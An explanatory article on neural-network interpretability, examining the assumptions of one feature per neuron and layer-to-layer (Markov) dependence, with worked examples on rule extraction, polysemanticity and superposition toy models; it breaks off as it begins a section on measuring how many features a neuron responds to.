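# One feature per neuron, and dependence on the previous layer only: two assumptions about neural networks and how to test them

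## Explaining a network neuron by neuron and layer by layer

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, adjusting them on examples until the outputs are good enough. Nobody knows in detail how the finished network works, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out. One of its oldest approaches is to work out what each neuron (the network's smallest unit) detects, and then to explain the neurons in each layer by those in the layer before. This approach assumes that each neuron stands for exactly one thing and that it depends only on the layer directly before it. Researchers adopted these two assumptions separately, often without stating them, and some methods need only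 one.

### Neurons, layers and features

A neuron is one unit of a layer. It takes the numbers that the units of the previous layer put out, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that input. For a whole layer at once,

h(l) = f(W h(l−1) + b),

where h(l) is the list of activations in layer l, h(0) is the input itself, W is a table of weights with one row for each neuron, b is the list of biases and f is the nonlinear function. Each layer has its own W and b. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

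Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a small example without biases in *Neuron Interpretation*. Three neurons have the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron in the next layer has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Its sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another neuron in the same layer has only negative weights, and its sum is about −3, which ReLU turns into zero. In convolutional networks, which process images, a filter applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image and produces a map of activations. Some researchers call the filter a neuron, while others use the word for a single position in the map.

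Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment of a text. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on one position at a time. An MLP block takes the stream as input, computes a layer of hidden units by the formula above, multiplies their activations by a second table of weights, and adds the result back into the stream. A transformer's neurons are these hidden units, taken after the nonlinearity. An MLP neuron's input therefore comes from a stream that every earlier block has added to, so it is less obvious what "the previous layer" means than in a plain stack of layers.

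A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the presence of a wheel or the fact that a text is in German. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), considers several sharper definitions and finds none fully satisfactory. If a feature has to be something that people can articulate, then features that no human understands are excluded. If any function of the input counts, then an arbitrary mixture of car and cat is as good a feature as car. He prefers to think of features as the independent units into which a network's representation decomposes, and admits that this is fuzzy. On the loosest definition, every neuron represents exactly one feature, namely whatever it computes, so the assumption of one feature per neuron could never fail.

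A label is the description an explainer gives a neuron, and it is a hypothesis about the neuron's feature. Explainers often treat that feature as either present or absent, although the neuron's activation varies by degree.

### The procedure, with a small example

Suppose a network classifies photographs of places. The explainer starts with one layer, shows the network many pictures, and notes which ones make each neuron respond. If one neuron responds to windows, another to wheels and another to car bodies, the explainer gives them those labels. The explainer also picks an activation threshold for each neuron, above which its label counts as present.

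Suppose a neuron in the next layer has a weight of 1 from each of the three detectors, weights of zero from everything else, and a bias of −1.5. If the detectors output either 0 or 1, its sum is −0.5 when one part is present, 0.5 with two and 1.5 with all three. After ReLU, its activation is positive only when at least two parts are present. The explainer can write this as the rule "if at least two of {window, wheel, body} are present, then car". In the layer after that, an output neuron for "street" may need both "car" and "building". The explainer replaces "car" in that rule with the condition for "car" and gets a rule for "street" that refers to windows, wheels and bodies. "Wheel" can be replaced in the same way by a rule about the features detected in the layer below it, and so on down to the pixels.

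The rule in the example can fail in two ways. First, the wheel neuron might also respond to clock faces. A clock beside a window would then activate the car neuron, and the rule would give the wrong answer because only one of the three labelled parts is present. Second, a much earlier neuron that detects grey asphalt might connect directly to the car neuron. Two pictures could then match on window, wheel and body but produce different activations in the car neuron, and no rule based only on those three labels could distinguish them.

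### The two assumptions stated

Write z_k(x) for the value of feature k on an input x, and h_i(x) for the activation of neuron i. The **one-feature assumption** is that for each neuron i there is exactly one feature k(i) such that

h_i(x) = g_i(z_k(i)(x)) for every input x,

where g_i is some increasing function. Once the value of that one feature is fixed, nothing else about the input makes a difference to the neuron. In the on-or-off version, g_i is a step from 0 to 1.

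A strict one-to-one claim adds that no two neurons of a layer share a feature, so k(i) ≠ k(j) whenever i ≠ j. The claim then has two parts, that each neuron has one feature and that each feature has one neuron, and either can hold without the other. A layer might contain two neurons that both respond only to wheels. Each neuron then has one feature, and "wheel" is a correct label for both, but someone who switches one of them off and sees no effect may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the wheel feature. Conversely, a layer's only neuron for wheels might also be its only neuron for clock faces, so that each feature has one neuron but the neuron has two features. When a feature is distributed, meaning that a pattern over several neurons represents it, the claim that each feature has one neuron is false. The claim that each neuron has one feature is then usually false too, because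 the same neurons tend to take part in many patterns, especially where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

The **Markov assumption** takes its name from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. For a neuron i in layer l it reads

P(h_i(l) | h(l−1), h(l−2), …, h(0)) = P(h_i(l) | h(l−1)).

In a plain stack of layers, each layer computes its activations h(l) from h(l−1) alone, so once the previous layer is known, earlier layers add nothing to the prediction of h(l). An explainer works with labels instead of exact activations. If c(l) is the list of labels present in layer l, the explanation needs earlier labels to add nothing to the prediction of c(l) once c(l−1) is known. This is a stronger assumption, because the label "wheel present" does not record how strongly the wheel neuron responded, and an earlier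 layer may still contain information about that strength.

If both assumptions hold, a network becomes much easier to explain. It has far too many possible inputs to go through one by one. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2^784 possible images of 28 by 28 pixels. Two layers of a thousand neurons each have a million weights between them, which someone could in principle read. Olah compares the task to understanding a compiled program without its source code. A programmer can do this without listing all possible inputs because the computer's memory divides into variables with separate meanings. Where neurons correspond to features, they serve as these variables, and he argues that each weight can then be understood on its own as a link between two features. Under the Markov assumption, explaining the car neuron requires the labels of only the previous layer, and its rule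 can be checked without looking at the rest of the network. The finished rules can then be combined by substitution into an account of the whole network. Errors carry over too, so a wrong label in layer three affects every rule in layer four that uses it.

### Rule extraction

Both assumptions are easiest to see in rule extraction, a line of research that aims to restate a trained network as a set of IF–THEN rules and was especially active in the 1990s. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a systematic review, distinguishes pedagogical from decompositional methods. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its inputs and predictions, so they don't explain individual neurons. Decompositional methods explain each neuron by approximating it with a simpler model.

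In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik were unusually open about the assumptions behind such methods. They wrote that almost all of these methods assume that every unit in the trained network is either active, with an activation near one, or inactive, with an activation near zero, and that training does not much change what the units mean. If a unit is either on or off, it can be read as a statement that is true or false. The labels for these statements came from an expert's rules, which their program, KBANN, translated into a network where nearly every unit corresponded to a term in the rules. Training then only refined the weights, so the labels were assumed to still apply afterward. Together, these assumptions amount to the one-feature assumption with the features' names known in advance.

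Their algorithm looks for rules of the form "if M of these N conditions hold". In one example, a unit has a threshold of 10.9 and seven incoming links, three with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. The algorithm groups links with similar weights and gives every link in a group the same weight. One larger weight plus all four smaller ones comes to 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two larger weights alone come to 12.2. The smaller weights therefore never affect whether the unit reaches its threshold, so the algorithm drops them. This leaves the rule "2 of {A, C, F}", where A, C and F are the inputs with the larger weights. On two problems from molecular biology, the extracted rules classified unseen stretches of DNA at least as well as the networks they came from, one of which had about 3,000 links.

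Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, found that the meanings of their units usually stayed stable during training, but noted an earlier suggestion that this may not be true in general. Their conditions were favourable. They had conceded in 1991 that randomly configured networks violate the method's assumptions, and nearly all of today's networks start from random weights. A few years later, Thrun made the objection general in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. He argued that a one-to-one match between units and rules is too strong a requirement for ordinary networks, because single hidden units in a distributed representation typically do not stand for clear logical entities.

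Most of this early work dealt with a single hidden layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED* (2016), extended it to deep networks, and their algorithm is the layer-wise procedure in nearly pure form, run backwards from the output:

1. For one output class, learn a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations of the last hidden layer. Its branches are tests such as "h2 > 0.5".
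2. For each such test, learn another tree that predicts its outcome from the activations one layer further back.
3. Repeat until the tests concern the inputs.
4. Merge the rule sets layer by layer, and delete conditions that are redundant or contradict each other.

DeepRED makes the Markov assumption explicitly, since every rule set describes a layer in terms of the one immediately before it. It is less clear how far DeepRED also assumes one feature per neuron. *NN2Rules* (2022) lists it among the methods that assume soft-binary hidden neurons, meaning neurons with an S-shaped response such as the sigmoid. But DeepRED's trees learn their own thresholds and can split the same neuron at 0.5 in one rule and at 0.8 in another, so the neuron need not be binary even though each test is. DeepRED also doesn't name hidden neurons, and they disappear when the rule sets are merged. *Efficient Decompositional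 Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes this merging as a term-by-term substitution, which replaces each condition on a hidden neuron with rules over the previous layer. If a hidden neuron mixes two features, the final rules may still be right, but nobody will be able to read the intermediate rules.

In one experiment, a network computed the parity of eight binary inputs (whether the number of ones is odd), a function that decision trees are known to learn poorly from examples. A tree trained only on the network's inputs and outputs never did better than chance on cases it had not seen. DeepRED, which also had access to the hidden layers, reproduced the network perfectly from 150 of the 256 possible inputs. Its rule set had 1,024 terms, the fewest possible for rules of this kind. Across all the networks tested, however, about 46 per cent of the runs ran out of memory or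 time. On images of handwritten digits, only 4 of 21 runs finished, and those needed a preliminary step that removed unimportant pixels.

The size of the rules is a recurring problem. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) measured how much accuracy is lost when the rules are made simpler. For a given neuron, they searched for the M-of-N rule R over the previous layer that minimises E(R) + βC(R), where E is the share of inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree, C is the rule's complexity, and β is the weight given to complexity. They varied β to compare simpler rules with more accurate ones. In the final layer the loss of accuracy was often small, and a rule over as few as 3 of 128 units could match the network's decision more than 99 per cent of the time. For the layers inside the network, they often found no rule that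 was both simple and accurate, and they concluded that rule extraction may be impossible as a general account of a network's internal logic. This result does not show which assumption is at fault, because a neuron that mixes features would produce it, and so would a neuron with one feature that depends on a hundred others.

Researchers still pursue this programme. In *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, Seidel and Borghoff (2025) treat each layer as a function of the previous one. They assign each neuron a composite symbol, made up of the symbols of the neurons in the previous layer whose weighted activation is "sufficiently relevant" to it. Repeating this for every layer yields a hierarchical decision tree. They do not force neurons to be on or off, and they stress that networks represent information in a distributed way, but they still give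 each neuron one symbol. Because that symbol can include anything that feeds the neuron, it comes close to the loose definition of a feature under which the one-feature assumption cannot fail. They built a working prototype but do not report how often the tree agrees with the network.

### One assumption without the other

It is possible to keep the Markov assumption and let go of the single neuron. Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues, in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (2020), took as their unit a typical pattern of activity across a layer. For a plain fully connected network they sorted the activation vectors of each layer into clusters and linked the clusters in a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model in which an unseen state moves on step by step and produces an observation at each step. The states here are the clusters, the steps are the layers, and the observations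 are the activations. Writing s(l) for the cluster in layer l, and leaving out an intermediate variable that handles the ReLU, the model is

P = ∏ P(s(l) | s(l−1)) · P(h(l) | s(l)), with the product taken over all layers.

The factor P(s(l) | s(l−1)) is the Markov assumption, applied to clusters. They tried it on a six-layer network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, with 1,000 neurons in each of the first five layers and 40 clusters for each layer. The most probable sequence of clusters for a photograph is its path through the network. In one example, the network mistook a car for a truck. In the third layer, the photograph was in a cluster from which images go on to either car clusters or truck clusters. The car's rear looked like the front of a truck, and the photograph went on to the truck clusters.

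In convolutional networks every position in the image has its own state, and exact calculation with the full model is infeasible. Konforti and colleagues therefore fitted the clusters separately in each layer and estimated the links between layers by counting which clusters occur together. They traced the class "pineapple" to a cluster they named "Grassy-head", then to one for vegetation, and then to green textures and diagonal lines. In these graphs the "previous layer" means the previous layer they chose to model, and in one large network they modelled only four layers. The network's formula guarantees the Markov assumption only for the full activations, so whether 40 clusters summarise 1,000 neurons well enough for it to hold between clusters has to be tested.

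Automatic labelling gives each neuron a description without necessarily describing how one layer produces the next. In Network Dissection, which Feucht and Bau summarise, a separate program marks where a concept such as "plane" or "fur" appears in each image. Each filter is then labelled with the concept whose regions best overlap the places where the filter is most active. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) analysed the 64 neurons of one layer separately, drawing labels from about two million Wikipedia categories. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80 per cent of its maximum and those that activated it to 20 per cent or less, then used a reasoning program to find the category that best separated the two sets. One neuron had a maximum activation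 of 10.90, which put the thresholds at 8.72 and 2.18, and was labelled "crosswalk". Some neurons received a pair of concepts, such as "footboard, chain".

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that information may be spread over several neurons and leave such patterns to later work. Their method discards every image in the middle range, between 20 and 80 per cent, where a neuron's weaker responses to other things would appear. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of new pictures found under that name strongly activated the neuron, regardless of how often other pictures did too. A neuron with a second, unrelated feature could therefore pass.

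## How neurons come to share features

Neurons that respond to unrelated features are easy to find. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats two examples from ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Researchers disagree about why training produces such neurons. The most influential explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so some neurons have to represent more than one. Others attribute them to accidents of training, or argue that many of these neurons represent a single feature that nobody had recognised. If the last explanation is right, better labels would rescue the neuron-by-neuron method, but they would not under the other two.

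### A layer as a table of neurons and features

Suppose a layer has m neurons and represents n features. Let a be the list of feature values on one input and h, as before, the list of activations. If each feature adds a fixed pattern of activity to the layer, in proportion to its value, then

h = W a.

This W has one row for each neuron and one column for each feature. The entry in row i and column k is the amount by which neuron i's activation rises when feature k rises by one. This W is different from the table of weights between two layers.

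Researchers call such a representation linear. The features can still be highly nonlinear functions of the pixels or words, because the formula only describes how the layer stores them. The hypothesis that networks store features this way has a good deal of support. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, draw on theoretical results that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features of their data, mixed linearly by some unknown table W.

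In this notation, the one-feature assumption means that every row of W has exactly one nonzero entry, which is positive. The strict one-to-one form requires the same of every column. W is then a permutation with scaling, so it only shuffles the features among the neurons and changes their units. The table below gives four versions of W for a layer with three neurons. Each cell is one row of W, with entries in the order wheel, window, clock face.

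| Case | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0 |
| Polysemantic neuron | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Duplicated feature | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Distributed features | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

A polysemantic neuron appears as a row with several non-zero entries. In the second case, neuron 1 responds equally to wheels and clock faces, and no other neuron responds to either, so later layers cannot distinguish the two. A duplicated feature appears as a column with several non-zero entries whose rows have no other non-zero entries. In the example of duplication, the layer does not represent clock faces.

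In the last case, each feature has a pattern over two neurons and each neuron takes part in two patterns, so no neuron has a correct one-word label. All three feature values can still be recovered exactly, because (h1 + h2 − h3)/2 equals the value of "wheel" and similar formulas give the other two.

### Why features might line up with neurons at all

Countless other tables would store those three features just as well, so it may seem surprising that any neuron represents a single feature. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats polysemanticity as a consequence of this freedom. One can describe the same point in many coordinate systems, and the network's own coordinates need not be the meaningful ones.

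This argument is persuasive for a transformer's residual stream. Someone could rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it to cancel the change. The network would behave identically, but the stream's individual coordinates would no longer correspond to the old ones. It therefore makes little sense to look for the meaning of a single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis.

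Neurons are different because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. If two neurons have sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the point becomes (√2, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the neurons' own coordinates are special. They form a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind.

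A privileged basis creates pressure for features to align with neurons. If a neuron receives only evidence of wheels, a slightly negative bias can filter out weak, misleading evidence while letting strong evidence through. If the neuron also receives evidence of clock faces, the threshold applies to the total, so weak evidence of each may add up to a false detection. But this pressure can be weak, because mixing two features does most of its damage when both are present. If each is present independently on one input in a hundred, both are present on only one in ten thousand, and the other inputs create little pressure to separate them.

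### Polysemanticity is not superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when they observe it responding to several unrelated features. Superposition is the claim that a layer as a whole represents more features (n) than it has dimensions (m). Superposition is a leading explanation of polysemanticity, and people often use the words interchangeably, but each can occur without the other.

The distributed case in the table has three features and three neurons. Every neuron is polysemantic and there is no superposition. Computation can produce the same appearance. Suppose a layer has to help multiply two numbers, x and y. A convenient way is to use the identity

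xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and to approximate each square with several ReLU neurons, which together trace out the curve in straight pieces. The neurons for the first square take x + y as their input, so they respond when either number is large. An experimenter who varied one number at a time would conclude that these neurons have two features, although the layer has more neurons than there are numbers to represent. A more extreme possibility is that a network memorises its training examples with arbitrary codes, in which case a neuron would respond to a jumble of examples and no list of features would describe it. The known constructions of this kind need weights so extreme that training is unlikely to find them.

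Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. The residual stream, for example, can hold far more features than it has dimensions, but it has no neurons. If a layer of neurons represents more features than it has neurons, at least one row of W must have at least two non-zero entries, which means that some neuron is shared by several features. But these features can be related. A layer could represent a hundred dog breeds with ten neurons for traits like ear shape and coat length. If the breeds are the features, this is superposition, but few people would call a neuron for floppy ears polysemantic.

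The distinction affects how an explainer can recover the features. If there are no more features than neurons and the features' patterns are independent, some linear transformation recovers all of them exactly, as in the sum for "wheel" above. If there are more features than neurons, no linear transformation can do this for every input, and the explainer has to rely on only a few features being active at a time. The theory of compressed sensing deals with this situation, and sparse autoencoders exploit it.

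### A network with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so it is hard to show directly that a network uses superposition. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the features themselves. Each input to their toy model is simply a list a of n feature values. Every value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers and then reconstructs it using the same table turned on its side:

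h = W a

a′ = ReLU(WᵀW a + b).

Training adjusts W and the biases b to minimise the loss

L = Σ I_i (a_i − a_i′)²,

summed over features and inputs, where I_i is the importance of feature i. The product WᵀW has one row and one column for each feature. Its diagonal entries show how much of each feature comes back, and the other entries show how much one feature leaks into the reconstruction of another. This leakage is the interference that makes superposition costly.

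One experiment used twenty features and five hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the final ReLU, the network always represented the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. With sparser data, it began to represent more than five features. The less important features shared dimensions first, usually in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. With still sparser data, the most important features shared dimensions too.

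The ReLU matters because it removes some of the interference between features. Suppose only one feature is active, and it adds a negative amount to another feature's reconstruction. The second feature should be zero, and the ReLU turns the negative number into zero. With a slightly negative bias, it also removes small positive interference. The linear network has no such filter, and Elhage and colleagues show that representing extra features is never worthwhile for it.

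They also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. If W_k is the column for feature k and Ŵ_k is the same column scaled to length one, its dimensionality is

D_k = ‖W_k‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_k · W_j)²,

where the sum includes feature k itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at particular fractions. Features at ⅔ formed triangles, those at ¾ tetrahedra, and those at ⅖ pentagons, with five features sharing two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model. They are more confident that superposition itself, and the contrast between clean and polysemantic neurons, carry over to real networks.

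### The smallest case, worked through

We can see why sharing helps in a model with two features and one hidden dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and when active its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The features are equally important, and the model has no bias term.

If the network keeps only the first feature, W = [1, 0]. It reconstructs that feature perfectly and outputs zero for the other. The other feature is active with probability p, and when active its value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its square averages 1/3. The expected squared error is therefore p/3.

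If the network stores both features with opposite signs, W = [1, −1]. The hidden number is a1 − a2, and the two outputs are ReLU(a1 − a2) and ReLU(a2 − a1). When only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. When both are active, the output for the larger is reduced by the smaller value and the output for the smaller is zero, so each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The expected square of the smaller of two such numbers is 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

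The loss from sharing is therefore p times the loss from keeping only one feature, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1. This comparison is slightly unfair, though, because a network that ignores a feature could still output its average. With a bias of p/2 for the missing feature, the loss from keeping only one falls to p/3 − p²/4. This equals p²/3 at p = 4/7, or about 0.57, and sharing is still better below that point. Allowing biases in the shared code as well could only extend the range.

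| p | One feature, zero for the other | One feature, best guess for the other | Both features sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00333 | 0.00331 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.098 | 0.270 |

Whether sharing a neuron reduces the loss also depends on how important the features are. Suppose the second feature has importance I, between 0 and 1, and there are again no biases. Ignoring it gives a loss of Ip/3, while sharing gives (1 + I)p²/6, because sharing also adds error to the first feature. Sharing therefore gives the lower loss when p is below 2I/(1 + I). A feature one tenth as important as its neighbour would have to be active on less than about 18 per cent of inputs. Since one loss is proportional to p and the other to p², the two curves cross at an angle, and the code with the lower loss switches from [1, 0] to [1, −1]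 as p falls past the crossing.

Elhage and colleagues found the same abrupt change in trained networks. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs on which features were active from 100 per cent down to 1 per cent, and trained ten networks at each setting. The results formed three regions with sharp borders, in which the network ignored the second feature, stored it in shared form, or gave it the only dimension and dropped the first. They call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. Because there is a region where superposition does not occur at all, they have some hope that researchers could eliminate it, though the networks would perform less well.

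### When the neurons have to compute

The hidden number in that example can be negative, unlike a ReLU neuron's activation. The toy model also only stores features, whereas neurons in a real network compute with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network to output the absolute value of each feature, with a ReLU on the hidden layer and separate weights into and out of it. Feature values now ranged from −1 to 1. Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), two neurons can compute one feature's absolute value exactly, and a network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

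With a hundred features and forty neurons, the network could compute at most twenty absolute values exactly. When the features were dense, each neuron still served a single feature, as expected from the privileged-basis argument. When they were sparse, the network computed more absolute values than it had enough neurons to compute exactly. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons served a single feature, usually one of the most important, while others were highly polysemantic.

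One arrangement that came out of training uses a neuron with unequal weights, for example

ReLU(2a1 − ½a2),

with output weights of ½ for the first feature and 2 for the second. If a2 is −1 and a1 is 0, the neuron's activation is ½. It adds the correct 1 to the second output and a small error of ¼ to the first. If a1 is 1 and a2 is 0, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but a false 4 to the second. Another neuron responds to the first feature and subtracts heavily from the second output, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. The label "feature 1" would fit this neuron's strongest activations and miss its other job entirely.

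Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Elhage and colleagues note that neurons in language models often look like this too, with a clear meaning at their strongest activations and a mixture of meanings at weaker ones.

### Sharing by accident

Superposition explains sharing as a good way to represent more features than there are neurons, but features can also share a neuron when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trained small networks with more neurons than features and still obtained some neurons that each represented two features. Training starts from random weights, which connect each feature slightly more strongly to some neurons than to others. A penalty on total activation then favours concentrating each feature on one neuron. This tends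 to be the neuron with the strongest initial connection to the feature, and it can be the same neuron for two features.

If each of n features ends up on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/2m. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is about five. Roughly half of these pairs have opposite signs and can persist because, as in the worked example, a ReLU at the output removes the interference when only one feature is active. Even with 10,000 neurons, the expected number of shared pairs is about 0.5. Superposition, by contrast, has no purpose once there are at least as many neurons as features.

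The kind of penalty that contributes to shared neurons here removed superposition in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, though it also raised the loss. A layer can therefore be free of superposition and still contain neurons that two unrelated features share.

### Sharing by resemblance

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, himself included, had misread much of the evidence for arbitrary sharing. Cammarata, who helped propose superposition, works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

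His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, which researchers had long described as responding to cat faces and the fronts of cars. After looking at the pictures again, he concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026), it responds to pool tables too, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The response to flames supports his interpretation, because we would expect it from a V detector but not from a detector of cats and cars. However, these are selected examples, and they don't show that shape is the only thing that affects the neuron.

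Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases come from what he calls recursive generalisation. As a neuron develops, it starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and can then add things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, quotes another case, in which a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses produced words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led to "pr".

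Superposition is only one of the five causes of apparent polysemanticity that he lists. The others are recursive generalisation, poor tools, poor explanations and poor learning by the network, for instance because of a bad architecture. He blames poor learning and poor tools for the fact that researchers once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is strong evidence that the last layer of a network that size need not be so hard to interpret. It is weaker evidence against a shortage of room in the original layer, since a change of architecture can also change how much a layer has to represent, and he himself says that architectural problems made the later layers overflow.

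For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit in which about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B had one main job. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, and each sign counts as a pole. Counting poles is reasonable if the two signs do different things, but it is a more lenient standard than one feature per neuron. The dimension in the worked example has one feature on the positive side and an unrelated one on the negative, so it would count as two poles with one main job each.

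The three explanations make different predictions about which features share a neuron. If sharing comes from resemblance, the things that activate a neuron should be alike in some respect, and intermediate cases should activate it too. If sharing is an accident, retraining from new random weights should produce different pairs. Superposition is harder to identify because it favours features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are alike. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks kept correlated features apart where possible and tended to place mutually exclusive ones in opposite directions. The same pairs could therefore recur in a second network even though their members have nothing in common, so a stable pairing does not by itself show that a neuron has generalised.

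### What counts as one feature

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about networks and partly about how finely to divide what a neuron responds to.

Suppose a neuron responds equally to cats and dogs. If the list of features contains "cat" and "dog", the neuron's row in W is (1, 1) and it has two features. If the list instead describes the same animals with "mammal" (cat plus dog) and "cat rather than dog" (cat minus dog), the row becomes (1, 0) and the neuron has one feature, although its activations are unchanged. Whether the neuron is polysemantic therefore depends on the list, and h = W a does not determine which list is right.

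The one-feature assumption narrows the choice a little, since only the feature's value may affect the neuron. A neuron that activates at 1 for every cat and 0.4 for every dog cannot have "mammal" as its only feature, because the presence of a mammal doesn't determine the activation. The "iy" neuron also fails by this standard, even if Cammarata is right about how it formed. He recommends treating such a neuron as having a few grouped meanings, which may be good practice but gives up the strict assumption. A defender could keep that assumption only by returning to the loose definition of a feature as whatever the neuron computes.

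Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature and wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. If a larger network has separate neurons for cats and dogs, then a smaller network's neuron that responds to both combines two features. In principle, we could use this definition to decide whether a neuron represents one feature or two without relying on taste, but the larger network might also have a neuron for mammals, and nobody knows how large the network needs to be.

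Another way to decide how many features a neuron has is to look at its effect on later layers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", since the software is called John the Ripper. The neuron therefore appears to have two features when labelled by its inputs, but only one when labelled by its effect on the output. Some neurons are harder to reduce to one feature. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The two are related, but "Colorado" is not a complete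 description.

There may also be no single right list of features. A model might place a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Some later neurons respond to elephants, because the model stores facts about elephants, while others respond to size, whether of an animal, a house or an economy. If the attributes are the features, W is one-to-one and there is no superposition, but if the animals are the features, a thousand of them share fifty dimensions. Both lists describe something that the later neurons use, and with either list alone, one of these groups of neurons seems to respond to a jumble of features. Merging the lists doesn't help, because each already accounts for all the activity in the layer, so the merged list would count everything twice.

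## Measuring how many features a neuron responds to

Once researchers decide what counts as one feature, they can test the one-feature assumption by recording a neuron's activations and checking whether anything besides its own feature affects them. Nobody can check this for every property of every input, so researchers use simpler tests. These tests measure different things, which partly explains why estimates of how often the assumption fails vary so widely.

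### Neurons against random directions

An early test compared single neurons with random directions in a layer. A direction is a list of weights, one for each neuron, and an input's value along it is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations on that input. A single neuron is the direction with a weight of one for that neuron and zero for the rest. If random directions are as easy to interpret as neurons, there is no reason to label neurons in particular.

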